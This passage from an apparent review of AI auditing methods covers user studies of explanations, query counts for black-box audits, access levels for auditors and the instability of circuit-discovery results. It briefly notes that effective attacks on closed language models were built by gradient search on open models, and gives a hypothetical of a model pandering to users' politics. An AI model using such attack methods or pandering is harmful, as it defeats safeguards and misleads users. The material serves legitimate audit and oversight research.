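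The rate measured against the model's labels is more relevant to understanding, and it more than tripled for film reviews. But workers could match the model just by following the highlights, since a highlighted "hilarious" reveals that the model classified the review as positive. To detect this, Schmidt and Biessmann divide the rate for the model's labels by the rate for the true labels. A ratio above 1 means that people's answers match the model's labels more closely than the true ones. For film reviews, the ratio was 0.71 without highlights and 1.2 with COVAR highlights.

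The highlights that improved people's labelling most also led them to repeat the model's mistakes, which an auditor needs to find. The gain did depend on which words the method selected. When Schmidt and Biessmann highlighted random words in the book descriptions, the rate fell 4.5% below the rate for plain text.

### A cue the examiner was not looking for

Auditors often have to detect that a model relies on a forbidden factor without knowing what that factor might be. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether post hoc explanations help with this task in image models (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*). They planted a cue, such as a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, in the training images of one class. To check whether a model relied on the cue, they added it to images that the model had placed in other classes.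 They called the model flawed if more than 85% of those images moved to the cue's class, and sound if, for every cue and class, fewer than 10% moved.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, to judge models that identified dog breeds. The researchers warned some participants that a model might rely on a false cue and did not warn the others. The control group saw only predictions. Other participants also saw a saliency map, a ranking of the concepts that mattered to the model, or the training images that had influenced the prediction most. Everyone rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings:

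| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept ranking | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No explanation brought the flawed model's rating below the midpoint unless participants received a warning, and then only the concept ranking did. The saliency maps and concept rankings had some effect, since people who saw them rated the flawed model a point lower than the sound one. But a median of 3 means the participants were undecided, and an auditor can't defend a finding on that basis.

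Auditors who already suspect a particular cue may not need an explanation. With only black-box access, they can add the cue to other inputs and count how many outputs change, as the researchers did to confirm that their models were flawed. The explanations in this experiment therefore worked best where auditors already have a more direct test.

In a computational test without participants, Adebayo and colleagues also found that saliency methods tended to highlight the tag even when the model did not rely on it. An auditor who trusted such a map could wrongly fault a sound model for using the tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a computed score to argue, more optimistically, that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. That would show that the explanations contain the information, but a person could still overlook it.

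### How accurate an explanation has to be

Developers often report that one explanation method is more faithful than another, assuming that more faithful explanations help people understand the model better. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by controlling how accurate the explanations were. They showed 200 people with university degrees a series of curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether a short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a dip, but random peaks and dips elsewhere made the stretch hard to find. A heatmap marked the stretch but did not show whether it contained a peak or a dip, so people could not tell the class from the heatmap alone.

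Baer and colleagues showed some participants a heatmap that completely covered the correct stretch of the curve, and shifted it for others so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Average share of correct predictions | Participants who named the right pattern |
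|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Explanations that were 70% correct were close to useless, since guessing would give 50%, yet a vendor could make that figure sound respectable. The difference in results between explanations that were 85% correct and those that were 100% correct was too uncertain to show whether small inaccuracies do harm. Even perfect explanations helped only some participants predict the AI well, while others stayed near chance.

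Some people predicted the AI's answers accurately but named the wrong pattern. An auditor could likewise predict a system's decisions and still describe them incorrectly in the report, so an evaluation for auditors should test whether people can identify the pattern as well as predict the decisions.

Participants also rated the explanations, but their ratings correlated with their own accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. In an audit, nobody knows beforehand whether the explanation is correct, so an auditor can't use a satisfaction survey to judge whether people have understood the model.

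Baer and colleagues used a simulated classifier with a single simple rule, so their overlap figures shouldn't be applied directly to SHAP scores on a loan model. Their result is still a good reason to doubt that a higher faithfulness score always means better understanding.

### Studies with professionals

The study in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) was closer to the work of a professional examiner. The researchers collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, five of whom were professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets, including credit applications and real card payments. Participants used a model's score and an explanation from one of eight versions of SHAP to decide whether each case was a risk. The versions differ in what they substitute for a missing input. In the control condition, participants saw no explanation.

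No version measurably improved accuracy. The odds of a correct decision ranged from 0.76 to 1.19 times those in the control condition, with margins of error wide enough to allow for a modest benefit or a modest harm. However, three of the eight versions raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 49% to 58%, and an examiner who is more confident but no more accurate will write a firmer report on the same evidence.

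The study also tested whether the usual functional metrics predict how people respond to an explanation. Better scores were not associated with higher clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on a few inputs, which developers often assume are easier to use, were associated with lower confidence.

The professional analysts were not detectably more or less accurate than the other participants. Their odds of a correct decision were 0.94 times those of the others, but the standard error implies a 95% range of about 0.66 to 1.34, so a real difference in either direction is possible. Even the professionals were judging individual transactions, whereas an auditor has to judge the model, and someone could be good at one task and bad at the other.

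A study with "auditing" in its title may not involve experienced auditors or test explanations. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes its 71 participants as auditors, but most had no experience of red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. They had 12 minutes for each condition. The experiment tested AI assistants that help people write test prompts and reports; it did not test explanations of a model.

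Accounting researchers study working auditors, though often to learn what makes them rely on advice. *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) examines whether more specific explanations from a human or non-human specialist affect how much financial auditors rely on that specialist. Yamoah (2026) suggests that experienced auditors resist AI-supported advice because it threatens their professional identity. Such studies can help a firm that wants its staff to use AI, but greater reliance is an improvement only if the advice is right.

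### Can lay people stand in for auditors?

The participants in Baer and colleagues' study earned £3 and typically finished in about 12 minutes. A bank validator may have weeks, knows what credit data normally look like, can query the model, and has to answer for a wrong conclusion. A validator might recognise at once that a postcode is standing in for ethnicity, which a lay participant would miss. So when lay people fail to find a flaw, it doesn't show that validators would miss it too.

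A common objection to expert trials is that they cost too much and end up too small. Suppose 20 examiners look for a planted flaw, and seven of the ten with an explanation find it, compared with four of the ten without. If the explanation had no effect, the same 11 people would have found the flaw in either group, and dividing the examiners at random would still produce a gap at least that large in the explanation's favour about 18% of the time. Baer and colleagues calculated that they needed 50 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points.

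Oliveira e Silva and colleagues obtained thousands of reviews from 37 people by giving each expert many cases. This helps, but it can't fully make up for a small group, because a hundred reviews by one analyst are mostly evidence about that analyst.

Some researchers use language models as cheap simulators of human participants. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), five simulators predicted another model's behaviour no better with its explanations than without them, unless the researchers had trained that model to explain itself. Even then, the explanations helped the weaker simulators and misled the stronger ones. Results like these apply to human readers only if the simulators make the same mistakes as people, so *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) includes a study with people to check its AI judges.

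The objection to lay participants seems decisive when a task requires knowledge of the field, such as recognising a variable that stands in for ethnicity. It is much weaker when the difficulty comes from limits of attention and memory, which experts share. A screen full of weights can overwhelm a validator too, and Suh and colleagues cite earlier work in which experts greatly overestimated how well they understood methods they had helped to design. Experiments with lay participants are therefore a reasonable way to discard bad explanations early.

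An explanation should still be approved for use in audits only after a trial in which working examiners look for planted flaws. Few supervisors could spare 100 examiners for this, but several agencies could pool their staff to run it.

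## What access an auditor needs and how many queries an explanation saves

Trials with working examiners are slow to arrange, and their results depend on who takes part. Another way to value an explanation, which doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of it, is to count the queries an auditor needs to reach an answer with a guaranteed error rate, first without explanations and then with them. A query is one input submitted to the model.

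In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) applied this measure to the single question of whether a model is sensitive to a particular feature, such as postcode. In their setting, the company keeps the model secret but answers queries. The auditor submits an input, receives the decision and an explanation, and then either submits another input or stops and answers yes or no.

### The cost without explanations

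Take two applicants who are identical except for their postcodes. If the model decides their cases differently, they form a responsive pair. The model is sensitive to postcode if at least one responsive pair exists. Let s be the share of all possible pairs that are responsive. Yadav and colleagues require two things of an auditor:

- If s is greater than a chosen threshold ε, the auditor answers yes with probability at least 1 − δ.
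- If s = 0, the auditor always answers no.

When s lies between 0 and ε there is no guarantee, because a limited number of queries can always miss a rare enough effect.

An auditor without explanations can test random pairs of inputs until one responds. If s, the share of pairs that respond, is greater than ε, the chance that n pairs all fail to respond is below (1 − ε)ⁿ. To keep that chance below δ, the auditor needs about ln(1/δ) ÷ ε pairs. Catching an effect on more than 1% of pairs with 95% probability takes 299 pairs, or 598 queries. For an effect on 0.1% of pairs, it takes 2,995 pairs. This method works for any model, including a deep network, and a responsive pair is evidence that anyone can check by running the same two inputs again.

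### One counterfactual for a linear model

Now suppose each decision comes with a counterfactual, meaning here the nearest input that gets the opposite decision. The hidden model is linear, with weights w = (3, 0, −1) and no constant term, and it approves when the weighted sum is positive. The auditor submits x = (1, 5, 1). The weighted sum is 3 × 1 + 0 × 5 − 1 × 1 = 2, so the model approves.

The decision boundary is the set of points where the score is 0. Changing a feature with zero weight adds distance without bringing the score any closer to 0, so the shortest route leaves that feature alone. The squared length of w is 9 + 0 + 1 = 10, and the nearest point on the boundary is

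x − (2/10)w = (0.4, 5, 1.2).

The counterfactual lies just beyond this point. The second feature is still 5, so the auditor knows for certain after one query that the model ignores it. The other two features changed by −0.6 and +0.2, which matches the ratio of their weights, 3 to −1. The auditor now knows which of the three features the model uses, but not the size of the weights or whether there is a constant term.

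The result depends on what "nearest" means. Yadav and colleagues use straight-line distance, but Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, note that counterfactuals are often chosen to change as few features as possible. A company following that rule could lower the first feature to just under one third and leave the others unchanged. An auditor who asked about the third feature would then wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it. The explanation suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that a different income would have changed the result, may well be of this kind, so an auditor can't rely on it for the one-query test.

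Any non-zero weight counts as sensitivity, but Yadav and colleagues prove that a tiny weight can affect only a tiny share of pairs. An auditor who gets a "yes" therefore still has to measure how many decisions the feature changes.

### Anchors and decision paths

An anchor is an explanation that gives a range for each input within which the decision always, or nearly always, stays the same. For example, a lender might state that it refuses everyone with an income below €20,000. The auditor then doesn't need to query applicants in that range. But if the lender is explaining its refusal of an applicant who earns €20,000, and the real cut-off is €30,000, the anchor is true but adds nothing, because the auditor could already infer from the refusal that a lower income would not help. In the worst case, auditing a linear model takes as many queries with anchors as with decisions alone.

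Typical anchors did better in experiments. Yadav and colleagues sampled up to 30 extra points from a box around each query and used them to reconstruct a linear model. On a dataset about adults' incomes, this took fewer than half as many queries as reconstructing the model without anchors.

For a decision tree, the natural explanation is the path of tests that led to the decision. If postcode is on the path, the auditor stops and answers yes. If not, the auditor changes one of the values on the path to send the next query down a different branch. In the worst case the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of nodes in the tree. The averages over 1,000 runs were much lower:

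| Dataset, feature and tree depth | Nodes | Nodes that test the feature | Queries with paths | Queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, gender, 9 | 188 | 3 | 11 | 248 |
| Income, gender, 15 | 1,158 | 31 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover, wilderness area, 15 | 4,196 | 57 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default, sex, 9 | 234 | 3 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default, sex, 15 | 1,030 | 20 | 54 | 905 |

All of these trees contained the feature, so the table gives the number of queries needed to find it. Showing that a tree doesn't contain the feature takes many more. The auditor can't safely rule it out until the queries have covered every path, and a tree has about half as many paths as nodes. For a tree the size of the last one, that would be around 500 queries, compared with the 54 needed to find the feature.

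A tree can test an applicant's sex and then reach the same decision on both branches, so finding the feature on a path doesn't prove that it affects the decision. Before reporting a finding, an auditor should look for a responsive pair, which is two applicants who differ only in sex and receive different decisions.

### Why the savings shrink for deep networks

These guarantees hold only if the auditor knows what type of model the company has and the company answers truthfully, using a method agreed in advance. The one-query result also requires a flat decision boundary. A deep network's boundary is curved, so a counterfactual describes only the part near one applicant. For example, the network might ignore postcode for high earners but rely on it for everyone else.

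*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) examines how many queries it takes to reconstruct a model from explanations that report the gradient, meaning how fast the output changes as each input changes. One gradient reveals all the weights of a linear model. For a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of h units, about h log h gradient queries are enough under certain conditions, while ordinary queries, which return only the output, must number at least on the order of d × h. With 500 inputs and 100 hidden units, and ignoring constant factors, that is several hundred queries instead of 50,000. The number of gradient queries needed grows with the number of hidden units, and the paper leaves open whether the result extends to deeper networks.

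An auditor may also be unable to get the nearest counterfactual. Barceló and colleagues showed that finding the smallest change is NP-complete for neural networks, and Artelt and colleagues prove that in some settings even a good approximation is hard to compute. Existing software usually returns a change that reverses the decision but isn't guaranteed to be the smallest. In the linear example, it might return (0.2, 5.3, 1.1), which gets the opposite decision but also changes the second feature. The auditor would then wrongly report that the model uses that feature.

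An audited party may influence the explanations it supplies, so an auditor has to check them independently, which can take more queries than the explanations save. Under the bound that Yadav and colleagues use, an auditor needs about 18,400 queries to estimate how often the decision stays the same inside a single anchor, to within one percentage point and with 95% confidence, compared with 598 queries to test random pairs at a 1% threshold. They conclude that an auditor who has good reason to distrust the company should skip the anchors and test pairs.

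Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, consider an auditor who can't choose the inputs, such as a consumer group that pools its members' decisions and explanations. A local explanation amounts to a simple rule that should hold across a region of similar cases, so checking it requires other cases from that region. If the region covers one applicant in a million, the group needs on the order of a million records. In an example they constructed with d inputs, any linear explanation of certain cases is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3¹⁻ᵈ of all cases, which is less than one in a billion when d is 20. Their analysis doesn't cover SHAP, whose scores have no definite region, and they accept that anchors may remain checkable for data with few columns. For models with many inputs, the only solution they see is to give an independent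 auditor more access to the model.

Random pair testing still works despite all of this, and it also works on a policy. For the collision-avoidance network, an auditor could change the previous advisory, hold the other six variables fixed and see whether the new advisory changes. But a random sample of states gives situations aircraft rarely encounter as much weight as common ones, and the test doesn't measure what a changed advisory leads to several seconds later.

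### What each level of access permits

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out which evaluations become possible as an auditor's access widens. The table adapts their scheme, with a row for explanations:

| What the auditor gets | Evaluations it permits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Test sets, paired inputs, trial-and-error searches for failures | Whether a rare failure is absent |
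| Outputs and explanations | The same, with fewer queries if the model is simple and the explanations are true | Whether the explanations are true, if the model has many inputs |
| Weights and internal activity | Searches for failures guided by gradients, study of circuits, further training to bring out hidden abilities | Why the developer built the model this way |
| Training data and documents | Tracing a bias to its source, reviewing the developer's own tests | What the finished model does |

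Their main argument against relying on outputs alone is that an auditor can find failures by querying a model but can't prove that there are none. There are too many possible inputs to test them all, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter, and output tests have missed failures that only unusual inputs trigger. An auditor who has the weights can compute which small change to an input moves the model towards a failure, then keep changing the input in that direction. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on closed language models by using this method on an open model and then trying the attacks on the closed one.

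Outputs also combine the effects of components that an auditor needs to assess separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter placed around it. The difference matters if another company will use the model without the filter.

Casper and colleagues give an example of what internal access could add. An auditor wants to know whether a language model panders to users' politics. Output tests can only pile up conversations in which it doesn't. If the auditor trains a classifier on the model's internal activity and the classifier can't tell conservative users from liberal ones, that is stronger evidence that the model won't treat them differently. It is still short of proof, since a better classifier might succeed where the first one failed. (Experiments known as auditing games have measured how much internal access helps investigators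 of language models.)

Even a small amount of internal information can save many queries. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that output probabilities let an evaluator estimate behaviour directly instead of sampling it. Suppose a language model gives a forbidden one-word answer once in every thousand runs of the same prompt. An auditor who sees only the answers needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the word at least once. If the word is a single unit of the model's vocabulary, an auditor who also sees the probabilities can read its probability, 0.001, after one run.

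Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, put more weight on outputs. They consider black-box access the minimum for any audit and full access to the development process often unnecessary. A decision that changes when only the postcode changes is evidence about the system itself, whereas a biased dataset may not have affected the finished model. An auditor can also repeat an output test after the company retrains or replaces the model. They accept that an auditor can't tell from outputs what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

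The two positions suit different findings, so they conflict less than their titles suggest. An auditor needs only responsive pairs to report that a lender uses postcode, but needs more than outputs to report that it never does, unless the model is small enough to test exhaustively. Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a statistical test in which the law's presumption determines who must produce the evidence. If the law presumed that a high-risk model was unsafe until shown to be safe, the developer would probably have to give access to the model's internals to show that it was safe.

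### Secrecy and security

Developers object that wider access could leak trade secrets or the model itself. The query counts support part of this objection, since a competitor can learn as much about the model from an explanation as an auditor can. In experiments on image classifiers, Milli and colleagues found that gradient explanations cut the number of queries needed to copy a model by orders of magnitude. Companies also fear that a copied model will expose personal data from its training records. For the most capable models, a leak could also endanger the public by helping someone carry out an attack.

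This is a good reason for a company to be careful about what it publishes, but a weaker reason to refuse access to a single auditor bound by confidentiality. Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of safeguard. First, an auditor can run tests through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or develop the tests on a mock model first. Second, the auditor can work at the developer's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. Third, contracts and professional rules can set penalties for leaks and conflicts of interest, as they do in financial auditing. They add that employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another.

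The technical safeguards are still incomplete. An interface that hides the weights may still return enough information to reconstruct them, so the developer needs a way to challenge particular requests and have someone independent rule on them. Yadav and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that could let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. Charnock and colleagues expect that such tools will have to become much more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale.

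While lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input and output tests. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It is somewhat persuasive for source code, which contains little of what a network has learned, but it is not an argument against access to the weights.

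Developers also have practical objections, since staff must supervise external evaluators and a long evaluation can delay a release. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues say that external evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025. They argue that evaluators can find obvious weaknesses in that time but usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. But a longer evaluation gives the developer more time to change the model before release. An audit report should therefore state which version the auditor examined and what access and time the auditor had.

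## Whether two auditors reach the same conclusion

Two auditors with the same access to the same version of a model can still reach opposite conclusions. A company facing a penalty can hire its own expert, and if that expert's equally credible analysis contradicts the regulator's, an appeal may overturn the finding.

Disagreement between auditors is also evidence about whether they are right. Faithfulness is hard to measure directly because usually nobody knows the right explanation of a deep network. But if ten auditors each give a statement, different statements contradict each other, and no more than four auditors give the same one, then at most four can be right, even if nobody knows which.

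### When attribution methods conflict

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies who used tools such as SHAP and LIME. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The data scientists compared which features came top, in what order and with which sign, rather than the scores themselves, because the methods use different scales.

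Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. Feature agreement is the number of features that appear in both top-k lists, divided by k. Rank agreement counts only those that also hold the same position. Suppose one tool explains a refusal by debts, income, missed payments and account age, in that order, and another by income, debts, missed payments and postcode. Feature agreement is 3/4 and rank agreement is 1/4. The first figure sounds respectable, yet only one of the tools names the postcode. (By this measure, two of the better SHAP tools in Blattner and Spiess's lending trial scored only 0.45 on complex models.)

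The researchers then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Later work attributes much of the conflict to methods that answer different questions. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) traces it more to how methods measure an effect than to differences in their quality. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features. It treats a disagreement as informative only if the methods use the same reference input and fill in missing values the same way. For example, Regulation B's two comparison groups can produce different main reasons that are both correct. But if one method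 gives different rankings on repeated runs with the same settings, the method itself is unstable.

A regulator can remove the first kind of conflict by naming the comparison group. The second kind needs a better method or more computation.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the model so that its explainers agree, which lets the developer adjust how much they disagree. This might give customers more consistent reasons, but an auditor should be wary of it, because two matching explanations no longer corroborate each other once a developer has trained for agreement.

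### Circuits and how researchers find them

An auditor with white-box access might try to avoid these conflicts by studying the network's own computation. In language models, this usually means studying circuits.

Most language models are transformers. Their layers contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. Every component reads from a shared running record and adds its result to it. Researchers draw this as a graph, with an edge wherever one component reads another's output. A circuit is a set of edges that performs a particular task nearly as well as the whole model.

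One of the most studied tasks is indirect object identification. Given "After Anna and Paul had lunch, Paul lent a book to", the model should continue with "Anna". An automated method called ACDC looks for the circuit as follows:

1. Run the model on the sentence and record what each edge carries.
2. Run it on a corrupted version with three different names, so that no name is repeated and there is no right answer.
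3. Replace what one edge carries with its value from the corrupted run, and measure how far the model's output probabilities move from the original.
4. If they move by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge, then go on to the next one.

The remaining edges form the circuit. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit that imitates the model less closely. The analyst has to choose τ, the corrupted sentences and the measure of change, and each has reasonable alternatives. For example, the analyst could substitute zero or an average over many sentences instead of a value from a corrupted sentence.

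### Thousands of defensible analyses of one task

In August 2026 Mahale tested whether such choices would change what a provider writes in the technical documentation that Annex IV of the AI Act requires. The open-source toolkit Glassbox already offers to automate this documentation, with circuit discovery among its methods. Its page still gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

Mahale listed seven choices, including the metric, the way of replacing an edge's value and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the plan before running anything. The options made 15,840 combinations for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on the indirect-object task. Of these, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. Fixed code then turned each circuit into a structured statement of properties such as its size and the band of layers it occupies. Because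 the same code produced every statement, no differences came from an analyst's wording.

If N analyses produce statements and n_c of them give statement c, the flip rate is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) ÷ [N(N − 1)].

This is the chance that two analyses drawn at random give different statements. The modal share, π*, is the share of analyses that give the most common statement. Under Mahale's rule, evidence is fit to file at tolerance α if π* ≥ 1 − α.

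If six analysts' statements split 3, 2 and 1, the sum is 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 8 and N(N − 1) is 30, so F = 1 − 8/30 = 0.73. The modal share is 3/6 = 0.5. At α = 0.2 the rule requires 0.8, so the evidence fails.

The rule is more lenient than it looks. If five of the six analysts agreed, the modal share π* would be 0.83 and the evidence would pass, but two analysts picked at random would still contradict each other one time in three (F = 0.33). A regulator who wants two auditors to agree 95% of the time needs a modal share of about 97.5%.

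For GPT-2 small, the flip rate over all 7,561 analyses was 0.73, far above the limit Mahale had set in advance, and the modal share was 0.41. The two most common statements contradicted each other, so the second was not a looser version of the first. The metric was the most influential of the seven choices, but holding it constant only lowered the flip rate to 0.59. Removing circuit size from the statement and comparing only circuits of equal size left a flip rate of 0.27, which was still above the limit.

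The drop to 0.27 greatly affects how to read the headline figure. Size depends heavily on the threshold, so two analysts who report different sizes may have found much the same thing at different levels of detail. An auditor who leaves size out of the report loses little and avoids most of the contradictions. Even so, a one-in-four chance that a second expert will contradict the finding would trouble most regulators.

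Mahale also compared the circuits with random sets of edges of equal size. These are some of the results:

| Edges in circuit | Usable analyses | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 519 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 200 | 199 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 236 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 2,000 | 312 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With up to 200 edges, discovered circuits produced more consistent statements than random sets of edges, which suggests that the discovery methods respond to something real in the model. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, the circuits' statements were less consistent than those from random sets. With 5,000 edges or more, every analysis and every random set produced the same statement. At that size the statement is so coarse that any set of edges produces it, so auditors can't learn anything about the model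 from the agreement.

The study covers only one small model and one narrow task, and Mahale says that the direction of the effect in larger models is not obvious. More than half of the planned combinations (52.3%) produced no usable circuit, and the failure rate varied across the options. One of the software library's seven documented discovery objectives would not run on the library's own standard task. The 73% flip rate gives every surviving combination the same weight, but real auditors would probably cluster around the software's default settings, so it does not predict how often two of them would disagree.

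Mahale has registered a replication with 924 combinations on Pythia-160m, a model from a different family, and promised to report the result either way. No results appear to have been published by early December 2026. *Beyond Patching* (November 2026) applies a new method designed for consistency to the same two models, but it compares the models with each other and doesn't vary the analyst's settings. It found that twelve tasks fell into nearly the same groups in both models. But the method assigned nothing to the first five layers of Pythia-160m, which the paper attributes partly to differences in architecture and training data and partly to noise. An auditor may therefore be able to apply a finding about which tasks belong together to another model, but not a finding about where in the network those tasks happen.

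### Why careful analysts diverge

Some of the divergence comes from the score that analysts use to decide whether a circuit is good. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined the published circuit for the indirect-object task. Its discoverers had measured how strongly the model prefers the right name to the wrong one, then how much of that preference remains when only the circuit is working:

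faithfulness = (circuit's preference for the right name ÷ full model's preference) × 100%.

The original score was 87%. Miller and colleagues changed details of the procedure, such as whether to disable whole components or single edges, and what value to substitute. Some versions scored above 100% and others below 0%. A score below 0% would mean that the circuit ranked the wrong name above the right one. They also reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure.

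Even the order of the arithmetic can change the score. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging the preferences first gives 2.5 ÷ 2.5, or 100%. Taking the percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On the real circuit, the second order also gave much higher scores. The scores also varied widely between sentences, so a circuit could match the model on average and still misrepresent it on many individual cases. This is a serious weakness for an auditor who has to explain a single decision.

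Miller and colleagues argue that some of these conflicts have no single right answer. They studied tiny transformers that researchers had built directly from a short program, so the correct circuit should have been known. In one, an edge carried only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing, so the edge drops out of the circuit, but replacing it with zero destroys the positions, so the edge has to stay. When the researchers defined the correct circuit with the same kind of substitution that the discovery methods used, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

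In the indirect-object task, replacing a component's activations with zeros tests for everything the model needs, including the part that recognises that a name should come next. Replacing them with averages leaves that part intact and tests only how the model picks the name. Two auditors who choose different replacements are therefore testing different things, and they should state in their reports what they tested.

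Two auditors may also reach different conclusions because they sample different sentences. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that a component's measured effect varies greatly from one input to the next and that circuit discovery inherits this variability. They treat a circuit as a statistical estimate. On that view, an auditor who reports a single circuit with no measure of uncertainty leaves out how much the result could change with a different sample.

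A larger sample will not help if the network has no unique explanation. An earlier paper from the same group listed every candidate explanation of very small networks trained on logical functions. Many different circuits reproduced the same network without error, a single circuit often had several valid interpretations, and several algorithms could fit the same network. The number of valid explanations rose sharply with network size.

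### Can different circuits do the same job?

These differences may not matter, just as two different route maps can get a driver to the same place. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the copying task, the model saw five words, a target word and ten distracting words, then the first five again, and had to produce the target. The researchers used ACDC to extract 75 circuits, varying how common the words were but keeping the task the same.

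In the largest model, two circuits extracted from equally common words shared, on average, 39% of the edges found in either one. Yet circuits from one sample worked almost exactly as well on another. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by at least three of the five word conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the full circuits added to a smaller common core. Swapping internal activity between rare-word and common-word inputs also left the models' copying intact.

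To check that their test doesn't always report "same job", Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow two different rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer. In six models, they confirmed separately that the rules relied on different components. Their procedure then found little overlap between the circuits for the two rules, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. This makes the result on copying much more convincing.

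Mahale disputes that the same reply applies to GPT-2 small. If that model's circuits did the same job, they should succeed and fail on the same sentences. Makou and colleagues found that pairs of circuits in their four larger models were both right or both wrong on 78–93% of examples. Mahale used the same measure on GPT-2 small and got 60%.

Raw agreement is a poor measure because two circuits that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of examples even if their errors are unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, so they agreed barely more often than their success rates would predict by chance.

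Correcting for chance also weakens the other side's agreement figure. The copying circuits were right on about 88–96% of examples on average, so they would agree on roughly 79–92% by chance alone. The per-example comparison therefore adds little evidence that the circuits do the same job, and most of the evidence comes from the transfer and swapping tests.

In Mahale's study, accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% across the circuit sizes, and guessing between two names would give 50%. A third of the usable analyses ended with circuits of ten edges. If these were the least accurate, as seems likely, many of the conflicting statements describe circuits that hardly perform the task and that a competent auditor would have rejected. Setting a minimum accuracy in advance would make the comparison fairer. It would not support the claim that the circuits are interchangeable, though, because kappa stayed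 below 0.05 at every size, including those where accuracy was high.

The two studies also changed different things. Makou and colleagues mostly kept the analyst's settings fixed and varied the inputs. When they moved the threshold by one step, circuits grew or shrank two- to threefold but transferred between conditions about as well as before, which supports leaving size out of a filed statement. Changing the discovery method had a more troubling effect. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits scored at least 88% on the copying task, while circuits of the same size found by a second published method scored at most 15%. So two auditors who each picked a reputable method could disagree about whether a circuit of that size explains the behaviour at all.

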